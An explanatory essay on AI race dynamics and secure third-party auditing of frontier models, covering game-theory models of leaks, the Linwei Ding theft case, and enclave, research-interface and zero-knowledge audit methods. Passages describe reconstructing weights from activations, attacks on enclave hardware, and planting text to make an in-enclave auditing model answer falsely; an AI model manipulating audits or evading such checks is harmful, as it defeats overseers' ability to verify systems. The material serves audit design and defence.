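The best-known analysis of what happens when rivals learn each other's position is a mathematical model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

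- Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s.
- The team with the highest score wins and builds the AI.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works.

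The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters more than dropping precautions, because a team that drops all of them gains at most 1 point.

The model assumes that teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. With n teams, the winner's level of safety is then as follows, with a maximum of 1:

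| What the teams know | The winner's level of safety |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | µ / (ne) |
| Only their own capability, x | x / (ne − e + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ / e, where Δ is the winner's lead in capability over the second team |

Suppose two teams have µ = 2 and e = 1, and Team A has a capability of 1.2 while Team B has 1.0. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level of 2 / (2 × 1) = 1, which is complete safety, and A wins with no risk of disaster.

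If each team knows only its own capability, A chooses 1.2 / 2 = 0.6 and B chooses 1.0 / 2 = 0.5. A wins 0.6 points to 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 40%.

If both teams know both capabilities, A chooses a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. B gets nothing if A succeeds, so it would give up almost all its precautions to win, which would bring its score close to 1.0. A therefore has to score 1.0 to stay ahead, which leaves 0.2 for safety.

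The result is different if A is far ahead:

| Capabilities | Neither known | Own known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1.2, B 1.0 | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| A 1.8, B 0.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The averages weight each outcome by its probability. For example, when teams know only their own capability, the more capable team wins, and its capability x has probability density x/2. The average risk is therefore the integral of (1 − x/2)(x/2) from 0 to 2, which is 1/3.

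In this example, leaks that showed both teams where they stood would raise the average risk from 33% to 42%. They would make close races much more dangerous and lopsided ones safer.

In the same model, making capabilities public can also lower the risk. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the average risk falls from 56% to 42%. A team that knows only that it is weak cuts corners even if its rival is weaker still, and if capabilities were public, it would know it didn't need to. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend more openness when both enmity and the importance of skill are low, and more secrecy when either is high. They add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

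The model covers only cases in which all the teams have the same kind of information. If information leaked from an audit, B would usually learn about A, but A would learn nothing about B and might not know about the leak. The model therefore doesn't show whether such a leak would make the race safer or more dangerous.

### When luck can decide the race

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption for a race between two states. If k₁ and k₂ are the states' scores after subtracting safety, the first state wins with probability

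e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is the race's "decisiveness". When m is low, luck matters a great deal. A state with a lead of 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20.

Cutting corners is tempting only if it greatly improves the chance of winning. In a highly decisive race between hostile states, public information is therefore more dangerous than private information, because states that discover they are close drop their precautions. In a less decisive race, they gain less from dropping precautions, and public information mainly shows weak states that they are too far behind to compete. In the paper's main simulation, with enmity of 0.9 out of 1, public information is more dangerous only when the decisiveness parameter, m, exceeds about 6.

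Nobody has measured m for AI. The paper suggests that decisiveness is low in early research and higher when a technology improves on an existing one. Frontier models mostly improve on earlier models, which suggests a fairly decisive race. But AI development has no agreed finish line, and a developer that is behind this year can still lead next year, which suggests a less decisive one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their findings with four historical cases:

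| | Small gap with the leader | Large gap with the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | Lower risk: South Africa's secret nuclear weapons | Higher risk: long-range missiles in the 1950s |
| Capabilities public | Higher risk: the Space Race | Lower risk: states that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

In the missile case, Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles to its own 40, yet by 1965 the American arsenal had grown to more than 1,000. Credible information about Soviet missiles might have prevented the rush. In the Space Race, by contrast, the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed Americans that a close rival had moved ahead, and they sped up their own programme.

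The four cases were chosen to illustrate the theoretical model, so they can't confirm it. They also concern governments, which can't observe a rival's missiles as easily as a developer can test a rival's public AI model. Developers already know roughly where they stand in the race from released products, so a leak about a developer's position would matter mainly for models that are still secret.

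Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster. Each state then takes less care, because its own precautions protect it less. This version fits AI better, since any developer with a powerful model can cause harm, even if it is not in the lead.

### When rivals can respond to each other

In both models, each competitor chooses its level of safety once. Real developers can watch each other and change that level, and secrecy can then make a race worse.

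*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, there is some chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows.

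When the danger is low, only racing is stable. When it is high, the firms can restrain themselves out of self-interest, with the leader pausing until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or restraint can be stable. But restraint depends on each firm being able to see whether the other is also holding back. A firm that can hide a new capability until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive.

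Suppose safety research allows two firms to develop AI at half their maximum speed. One firm secretly goes at full speed, and its rival finds out six months later. By then, the cheating firm has made six months' worth of full-speed progress and its rival three, a lead of three months. If the rival had found out after one month, the lead would have been only two weeks.

If two firms have agreed to limit their models' capabilities, audits could slow a race between them by revealing each firm's internal capabilities. A leak could also expose cheating, but it would be unreliable and might give away know-how. A short statement from an auditor that both firms trust would be much safer, because the auditor could confirm that neither firm's internal models exceed the agreed level without revealing how either firm trained them.

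Fudenberg and Koh's model relies on some strong assumptions, such as that safety research advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. Openness also doesn't always help in the model, since firms may race in full view of each other if they consider the danger low. But Fudenberg and Koh found that better information about rivals can make developers more careful when they can respond to what they see, which weakens the claim that such information makes them less careful.

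### Do competing developers cut safety?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should encourage AI companies to invest in preventing many kinds of accident, since business customers are unlikely to keep paying for a system that, for example, deletes their files. This reasoning doesn't hold for catastrophic risks, because such events are rare or have never happened, and much of the harm would fall on people who aren't customers. The paper contends that companies are neglecting research on these risks, and cites reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

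Having more competitors may add to the pressure to move quickly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which more resources go towards speed when an industry is split among more firms. A leak that helped a new company reach the frontier could have this effect even if the ranking of the leading companies barely changed.

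This is reasonable evidence that competition weakens some precautions, particularly those that customers don't notice, but it doesn't show how much an additional leak would matter. Companies that rushed their tests did so without any leak from an auditor, because public releases and the fear of losing customers already put them under pressure.

### What a leak adds to the know-how rivals already have

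A rival has several ways to get a developer's methods without an auditor. One is distillation, which any customer can attempt. In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had distilled its models. OpenAI didn't publish that evidence, so outsiders can't judge how much DeepSeek gained, if anything.

Rivals can also hire a developer's staff, read published research and study open models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that open models were only slightly behind the best closed ones.

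| Source of know-how | What a rival can learn | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | How the model answers a large number of questions | The training method, failed experiments |
| Hiring staff | Skills and a sense of which ideas work | Documents and data that staff may not lawfully take |
| Research papers and open models | Published methods, complete weights of open models | The latest closed models and unpublished methods |
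| A leaked audit file | Unreleased results, untested safeguards, sometimes training details | Whatever the developer withheld from the auditor |

An audit file could therefore contain things that a rival can't easily get elsewhere. Auditors may also see a model's raw chain of thought, which some developers hide from customers and which could be more useful for distillation than final answers. A safety audit usually collects far fewer answers than a company would want to train a large model, but a thief could use a leaked login to collect more.

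Open models lag only a short time behind the leading closed models, which limits how long a secret is useful. If a rival would have worked out a method within three months anyway, a leak saves it at most three months. A 5% chance of such a leak would shorten the developer's lead by less than five days on average. That average can be misleading, though, because three months might matter a great deal near an important breakthrough. Full details of a training method that rivals have failed to find for two years deserve much better protection than last month's test scores.

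A leak that helps a laggard catch up could make a race more or less dangerous, depending on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of technology races between states, finds that when the states are only moderately hostile, a laggard doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. Leaked know-how could therefore lead it to use the technology sooner. When hostility is high, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the same study, so a leak that narrows the gap could reduce the danger.

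Leaders can also use know-how to make a race safer. According to *The IAEA Solution*, a leader can sometimes persuade a laggard not to pursue a dangerous technology by sharing other discoveries with it. If those discoveries leak, the laggard gets them without promising anything in return, and the leader has less to offer in negotiations.

### Theft by states

A state can do harm with a stolen model even if it never catches up in AI development. For example, its intelligence services could immediately use a stolen model that was good at hacking. The size of each developer's lead is therefore a poor guide to this danger.

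Hurel and colleagues call it a "material risk" that state-sponsored or financially motivated attackers could exploit third-party access. The risk is greatest if an auditor holds a copy of the weights, but a state that stole a login to a model without safety mitigations could also use that model until the account was closed. Few auditors could keep out the most capable states, the attackers at the top of RAND's scale of security levels.

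In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), people played the parts of states and companies in an AI race. Stealing weights or training secrets was among the most common moves. The paper warns that failing to prevent such thefts late in a race could help set off a conventional or nuclear war. Players don't face the consequences that real governments do, so the games are better at suggesting what could happen than at showing how likely it is.

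The best-documented theft of AI secrets involved an employee. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Prosecutors said he took more than 500 files, then raised the count to more than 1,000 in a later indictment.

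While still at Google, Ding took part in investor meetings for one Chinese technology company and founded another. His own company said in a document that it only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors also said he had an intern use his Google ID card while he was in China so that he would appear to be at the office.

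A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the thefts as for China's benefit. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions but left the trade-secret convictions in place. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

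On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too lenient for a "systematic, brazen" theft. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

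The case shows that a trusted insider can take a large amount of valuable material to help a new company compete, but not that the Chinese government directed the theft or that either Chinese company caught up with Google. Most auditors would have had no reason to see these files, because they concerned computing equipment rather than a model's behaviour. Under the access levels described earlier, only auditors with the highest level of access would see detailed hardware specifications.

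### One auditor with several developers' secrets

METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. An attacker who broke into an auditor like this might obtain secrets from several leading companies at once. The auditor might also be the only outsider able to compare their unreleased models, so a leak could show every rival where it stood. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that this is the most dangerous information to reveal in a close and hostile race.

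Suppose five developers each have their own auditor, and each auditor independently has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year. The chance that at least one developer's secrets leak is then almost 10%, but the chance that all five developers' secrets leak is practically zero. If the five developers instead share one auditor with the same 2% chance of a breach, the chance that all their secrets leak together is 2%. The expected number of affected developers is 0.1 a year in both cases, but a leak affecting all five is far more likely with a shared auditor.

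A shared auditor's chance of a breach might not be 2%. It would be a more valuable target, so states and criminals would probably try harder to break in. But it could also have more money and experience than five small auditors, and so better security. If its chance of a breach fell below 2%, concentrating the work would reduce the expected number of leaks, but one breach could still expose everything.

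Using several auditors for each developer, as the conditions for embedded evaluators require, doesn't solve the problem if the same few auditors work for every developer. With three auditors that each held all five developers' secrets, the chance of a leak affecting all five would rise to almost 6%. An auditor can limit the damage by giving each client a separate team and separate computers, with no single account that can open all clients' files. That would make it harder to compare developers, but a few people could still compare conclusions without seeing the underlying files.

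### How audits could make races safer

Audits can also prevent leaks. Brundage and colleagues include information security among the four areas an audit should cover, and give model theft as an example of what can go wrong. An auditor might discover that a former employee's account still works, or that too many engineers can copy the weights.

An audit reduces the overall risk of theft only if it lowers the developer's risk by more than the auditor adds. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of losing a model in a year, and an auditor that holds a copy adds an independent 2% chance. The audit must then help the developer cut its own risk to about 8.2% just to keep the overall risk at 10%. An auditor that never holds the weights adds less risk, so a smaller improvement at the developer would offset it. An auditor that tests only how a model answers questions is unlikely to find weaknesses in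 the developer's security, so its audit is unlikely to reduce the risk of theft.

Audits could also reduce suspicion. A developer that believes a rival is secretly racing ahead has a reason to rush, as the United States did with missiles in the 1950s. Reliable evidence that the rival is keeping to an agreed limit would remove that reason. This works only if the developer trusts the auditor, so an auditor that hides embarrassing findings to please its client would be of little use.

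The problem is harder between states. Under an agreement between the United States and China, each side might most trust the inspectors whom the other most wanted to keep away from its models. Inspectors would therefore need a way to confirm that each side was keeping to a limit without learning how to build its models.

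## Auditing without handing over the sensitive material

An auditor can often answer a question without holding the sensitive material. For example, an auditor checking whether a developer trained on a particular book needs only a yes or no, not a copy of the training data. If the developer keeps the data, a later break-in at the auditor exposes little more than that answer.

It is hard to make the result trustworthy because a developer that runs the check itself could change it. Four methods address this problem.

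| Method | How it works | What the developer still reveals | Whom each side must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | The auditor sends an analysis to the developer's servers and receives the results | The results | The auditor trusts the developer to test the right model. The developer trusts its own limits on results |
| Supervised room | The auditor works on the developer's premises and computers | Everything the auditor reads and remembers | The auditor trusts that the material is genuine and complete. The developer trusts the auditor's staff to keep quiet |
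| Secure enclave | Both sides send material to a sealed computer that runs only code they have approved | The results and much of the code | Both trust the chip makers and whoever checks the chips' signatures |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The developer runs the check and attaches a mathematical proof that it did so correctly | The result and, in the system described below, the model's architecture | Neither has to trust the other, but both rely on standard cryptography |

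### Research interfaces

A research interface lets an auditor run tests on a model that stays on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues call the strongest version "de facto white-box access", where the auditor can run any analysis on the model's internals but can't copy the weights. OpenAI offered a limited form of this by early 2024, letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 without seeing its weights.

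It is difficult to write an analysis for a model or dataset without seeing it, so the developer can supply a mock version with the same format but invented contents. The auditor writes and corrects the analysis on the mock version, and the developer then runs the finished code on the real one and returns the results. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a trial in which outsiders investigated a non-public training dataset hosted by EleutherAI, an AI research group. The trial was meant to demonstrate the method rather than to learn about that dataset. OpenMined is a non-profit that makes PySyft, software for this kind of work.

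Casper and colleagues warn that even when the weights stay on the developer's servers, an auditor may be able to reconstruct them from some results, such as the products of weights and activations.

Suppose part of a model multiplies two incoming numbers by two secret weights and adds the results. An auditor sees that inputs of 1 and 2 give 8, and that inputs of 3 and 1 give 9. Only the weights 2 and 3 fit both results. The same algebra works for a full weight matrix, W. If the matrix X holds the numbers entering W and Y holds the numbers coming out, then Y = WX. An auditor who has X and Y can solve for W once X has as many independent columns as W has inputs. Each token of text supplies one column, so a matrix with 8,192 inputs would need at least 8,192 tokens, or perhaps 6,000 words. Rounding would make the recovered weights slightly inexact, but they would keep most of their value to a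 thief.

By contrast, Casper and colleagues think that sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to pose a significant risk. A rule that no weights may leave the server would therefore forbid some harmless requests and allow some dangerous ones. The developer has to consider what an auditor could work out by combining all its results, including those from separate requests. Casper and colleagues suggest letting the developer object to a particular request and having someone adjudicate. The adjudicator should be independent, because a developer with the final say could use security as an excuse to block an embarrassing test.

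A research interface does little to protect the auditor, because the developer can see the auditor's questions and could run them on a safer model than the one it sells.

### Supervised rooms

Some work, such as reading source code or following a suspicious result through several documents, is hard to write as a program in advance. For such work, the developer can host the auditor in a supervised room. The auditor leaves phones and laptops outside, uses a computer with no outside connection, and takes away only notes that the developer has checked.

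US software lawsuits offer a precedent. The opposing side's experts commonly read source code on an isolated computer, with limits on how much they may print. Copyright plaintiffs have searched AI training data under similar rules. A private audit has no judge to enforce such rules, so the parties have to put them in their contract.

Casper and colleagues also point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Its inspections show that outsiders can regularly inspect very sensitive sites. However, the agency's inspectors mostly check material that they can measure, whereas much of what an AI auditor might reveal is knowledge. An auditor who works in a room that prevents files from being taken out can still remember a training method.

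Developers already use confidentiality agreements to limit leaks by their own employees. Casper and colleagues are unsure whether developers could, without legal backing, give auditors equally strong reasons to follow such agreements. They also argue that employees may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors.

Supervision can also compromise the audit. A developer that reads the auditor's notes learns what the auditor suspects, and the developer chooses which files to put on the computer. METR's embedded team at Anthropic has more freedom but still works on company equipment.

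### Secure enclaves and remote attestation

A secure enclave lets the developer and the auditor keep secrets from each other. The developer supplies the weights, the auditor supplies the test questions, and a computer that neither can look inside runs the model on those questions. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a temporary key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops.

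Encryption is no use if the software inside the enclave simply sends the secrets out. Each side therefore has to know exactly what software is running before it sends anything. Remote attestation provides this information. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how it works:

1. As the enclave starts, it calculates a hash of each layer of its software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character.
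2. The enclave creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the enclave has the private key to read it.
3. The chip signs a report containing the hashes and the public key, using a secret that the manufacturer built into it. The report also includes a random number that the auditor or developer has just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
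4. Each side uses the manufacturer's certificate to check that the signature came from a genuine chip, and compares the hashes with those of the software it approved.
5. If everything matches, each side encrypts its material so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it.

A hash shows that software hasn't changed, but not what it does. Its developers should therefore publish source code that always compiles to the same program, so that anyone can rebuild it and check that the hash matches. This isn't possible for the lowest layers, which the chip manufacturer keeps secret, so both sides have to trust the manufacturer.

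The code that runs a model can itself be a trade secret, as can an auditor's method of scoring answers. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code. The enclave would check that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, such as addition and multiplication, that can't send data anywhere. The auditor would then know that the hidden code couldn't pass the questions to the developer, even without knowing what the code calculates.

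### Testing a Gemini model in an enclave

In August 2026, Google announced that outside evaluators had used an enclave to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models. One evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the auditing organisation where Brundage works. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the aim to keeping exam questions from a student. If test questions get into a model's training data, the model may score well because it has seen them before.

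AVERI used questions from MLCommons, an organisation that produces standard tests for AI. The questions were sensitive in themselves because they covered subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. They also came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed, so a leak would have made them useless for testing.

The enclave ran on Google's cloud, using an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 GPU, a chip suited to running AI models. Under the procedure, whoever starts the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power. Each side obtained and checked the signed hashes. Google then sent in the weights, and AVERI sent in its encrypted questions. Once both sides had approved the code, the model answered the questions inside the enclave. AVERI decrypted the answers, and its staff judged whether they were safe. Shutting down the enclave destroyed the keys to whatever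 remained in its memory.

AVERI learned how the model answered without seeing its weights. Google saw neither the questions nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a similar test with its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore.

The technical report gives no scores, model size or running time. It cites an overhead of less than 5%, but that figure comes from NVIDIA in 2023, not from measurements in the trial. All accounts of the trial come from organisations that took part.

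The questions had less protection than the design called for, because AVERI had to place a good deal of trust in Google, the company it was hiding them from. Some of Google's code used proprietary functions that the project could neither replace nor open to inspection, so AVERI couldn't be sure what all of it did. AVERI knew about the hidden code and accepted it. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild part of the system software to check its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

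This trial put the weights at little risk because they never left Google's cloud. Ordinary remote testing would have protected them as well, but it would have shown Google the auditor's questions. The trial is therefore better evidence that a developer will let an auditor keep secrets from it than that enclaves make it safe to send weights elsewhere.

An earlier trial, in 2024, involved no real secrets. OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AISI tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. The computers took 71 seconds to transfer the material, run the test and return the results. People spent the rest of the time writing the test and agreeing to it. Two years later, the report on the Gemini trial named legal agreements and code review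 as the main bottleneck.

### What enclaves cost

Early enclaves were slow mainly because they couldn't use GPUs. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues ran three standard tests in an Amazon enclave on Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave's memory. The table compares the results with those from the same compressed model outside an enclave and from the uncompressed model on a GPU.

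| | Ordinary processor, enclave | Ordinary processor, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost. Running without a GPU raised it far more, and together they made the test about 48 times as expensive. The lower score on general knowledge comes mostly from the compression and other settings, so an auditor who tests a compressed model may be testing something slightly different from what customers use.

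Newer enclaves include GPUs and can hold much larger models. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tested GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that enclave protection made the model 6.7% slower in ordinary use and 33.4% slower while an analysis tool copied out its activations. Their company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclave platform and benefits from good results.

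The difference comes from communication between the chips. Normally, the GPU replays a recorded sequence of operations for each token and needs few instructions from the main processor. The analysis tool interrupts this sequence to copy the activations, so the processor has to send instructions one at a time, and encryption slows each exchange. In separate measurements, apparently on another model, using the tool without an enclave took about 3.5 times as long as ordinary use. The enclave then added 38%. For white-box work, the analysis itself may therefore add much more time than the protection.

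These figures suggest that speed is no longer a good reason to refuse an enclave audit of a model that fits on one machine. Larger models need clusters of machines, which the Gemini team has not yet tried. Developers may build some of the necessary equipment for other purposes. Anthropic has described using attested servers both to protect its models' weights and to prove that users' data stay private.

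### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose Anna wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours. Ben holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. Anna then looks at the balls again and tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

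*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the standard definition of a zero-knowledge proof, which uses a public statement x, a secret w and a relation R. The developer proves that it knows a w for which (x, w) belongs to R. In an audit, x might be "the model with this hash answers 90% of these questions correctly", and w would be the model's weights. A sound system makes it practically impossible to prove a false statement, and the proof reveals nothing about w except that it exists.

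Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built an audit system on this principle, called ZkAudit:

1. The developer publishes a hash of each item in its training data. The hashes don't reveal the data, but they stop the developer from changing them later.
2. The developer trains the model and publishes a hash of its weights, with a proof that the weights came from training on those data.
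3. An auditor sends a question in the form of a program, such as one that checks whether any training image closely resembles a certain photograph.
4. The developer runs the program and publishes the answer, with a proof that it used the same data and weights.

Anyone can check the proofs later, without the developer's help.

The proofs take a lot of computation to produce because a model performs an enormous number of steps, and each one, even rounding, has to be turned into a set of equations. For example, proving that 17 divided by 5 rounds to 3 means showing that 2 × 17 + 5 = 2 × 5 × 3 + 9 and that the remainder, 9, is at least 0 and less than 10.

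Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested the system on a film recommender and on MobileNet v2, an image-recognition model with only a few million parameters. At the highest precision, proving one training step on one image took 328 seconds, but checking the proof took a hundredth of a second. The table shows the computing costs of some complete audits.

| Question | Material | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does the training set contain images like a copyright holder's? | 1,020 pictures of flowers | $108 |
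| Where does a film rank among recommendations, to within 5 percentage points? | Film recommender | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 percentage point | Film recommender | $10.59 |
| How would recommendations change after different training? | Film recommender, trained twice | $8,456 |

These prices are low enough for small models, and the fixed-precision arithmetic that the proofs require reduced accuracy on the image tasks by less than one percentage point. These results are weak evidence about frontier models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls proofs about running a model "computationally prohibitive" for language models with tens of billions of parameters, and GLM-5.1 is more than ten times that size. Proving how a developer trained a model is substantially harder, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

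ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture, which Anthropic withholds from METR. It proves that a model was trained on a certain dataset but doesn't show that the data are sound, so the proof would still succeed if someone had planted harmful examples in the dataset before training.

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for occasional audits in which the parties will trust only cryptography and want evidence that others can recheck. It recommends enclaves instead when the parties are willing to trust hardware. This difference would matter greatly for an agreement between the United States and China, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies and Chinese inspectors might not accept their signatures as evidence about an American model.

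### Attacks on enclave hardware

Enclaves are weakest against someone with physical access to the machine. Research published in 2025 casts doubt on Trask and colleagues' claim that a cloud provider couldn't recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory. Schnabl and colleagues cite an attack that tampers with how a machine addresses its memory, and other researchers that year extracted secrets by intercepting signals between processors and memory. Manufacturers can fix some of these weaknesses. An auditor or developer can refuse to use a machine without the latest fixes, but neither can rule out unpublished attacks.

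It is generally safer for the developer to host the machine than for the auditor to do so. If the auditor hosts it, a successful attack on the machine could expose the weights. Hosting by the developer leaves the weights no more exposed to outsiders than before, and an attack would mainly give the developer the auditor's questions, which would usually do much less harm than leaked weights. But a developer that extracted the chip's signing secret could also forge the result, which would defeat the purpose of the audit.

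Schnabl and colleagues point out that repeating the test on enclaves from several manufacturers could guard against forgery, but would make a leak of the secrets more likely. If an attacker has an independent 1% chance of breaking each of three enclaves, the chance of forging all three results is one in a million, but the chance that at least one enclave leaks the secrets is almost 3%.

### Answers that reveal too much

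All four methods have to release an answer, and the answer may itself be the secret. xAI said it feared OpenAI would discover that xAI was using an important dataset. Even a perfectly secure audit would reveal this if it answered "yes, xAI trained on this dataset". A rival posing as a copyright holder could ask about one dataset after another and build a list of the developer's sources. Adding noise, as in differential privacy, protects individuals in a dataset but would not hide which datasets a company used.

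Limits on how much information can leave an enclave work better against theft of the weights. A test score takes up a few bytes, while the weights of a 744-billion-parameter model would take up about 744 gigabytes at one byte each. White-box analysis is harder to control because its outputs can be large. If one layer of a model produces 8,192 numbers for each token, at two bytes each, its activations for a million tokens would fill about 16 gigabytes. It is safer to analyse the activations inside the enclave and release only a summary. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar design that gives auditors analytical signals from inside the model but not the raw weights, and controls what leaves the enclave.

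Details about the test can also reveal sensitive information. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that developers may consider even the size of the weight file highly sensitive, and anyone who knows how long a model took to answer on known hardware may be able to estimate the model's size. When a model runs on many GPUs, the timing of messages between them might reveal more.

### Questions that a program can't answer

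Enclaves and proofs only work for calculations that somebody has already specified. They suit a question such as "how often does this model give instructions for making explosives?" but can't show whether managers ignored a warning, or why a company gave emotional reactions five times the weight of a like. To learn those things, an auditor has to interview people and read documents, and often doesn't know what to ask until something looks odd.

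A language model inside the enclave could make inspection more flexible. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) explores this kind of approach, using attested hardware to audit private software projects. An auditor could ask whether a developer's code contains a certain safeguard and receive only a short answer. But the model might analyse the code incorrectly, and a developer could plant text to make it give a false answer. If the model is open, the developer can test that text on its own copy until it works.

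None of these techniques alone can show that the auditor has seen everything. An enclave can prove that a particular model passed a test, but the developer might offer customers a different one. Schnabl and colleagues partly solve this by having customers also use the model through an enclave, so they can check that its hash matches that of the audited version. That doesn't help with models a company uses only internally, or with a second dataset it never mentions.

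Someone with broad access to the company has to look for what is missing. An embedded evaluator could do this, turn the most useful questions into programs that run regularly in an enclave, and return periodically to check that the programs still cover all the relevant models. Between visits, the evaluator would need to hold only the answers.

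## Security standards for auditors, scaled to what they hold

Even an auditor that works through an enclave or a supervised room usually keeps some information, such as passwords, logs of its own tests and notes on weaknesses. Its staff also remember what they read. A scaled security standard would protect whatever the auditor still holds. Before receiving sensitive material, the auditor would have to prove that its protections are proportionate to the harm a leak would do.

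Parts of this proposal already have support. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, calls for "security readiness", meaning that auditors show they can handle privileged access before they get it. It also calls for particularly good security when a developer shares a model with fewer safeguards than the public version. Hurel and colleagues want to require an assessment of the auditor's security before access begins. Neither specifies how much protection each kind of material needs.

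If p is the chance that an auditor leaks an item in a year and H is the harm the leak would do, then p × H should not exceed R, the most expected harm per year that people are willing to accept. With R at $50,000, an auditor could hold a file whose leak would cost $500,000 if the chance of a leak were 10% or less. For a training method worth $50 million, the chance would have to be 0.1% or less. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, especially when a leak might help someone attack a power grid, so a workable standard would sort material into a few broad tiers.

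### Why one fixed standard fails

A single security test for all AI auditors could be too weak for those that hold the most sensitive material. A test that covers strong passwords, software updates and staff training, for example, would be enough for a university group that compares public chatbots' answers to men and women, but it wouldn't protect a copy of a model's weights from a foreign intelligence service.

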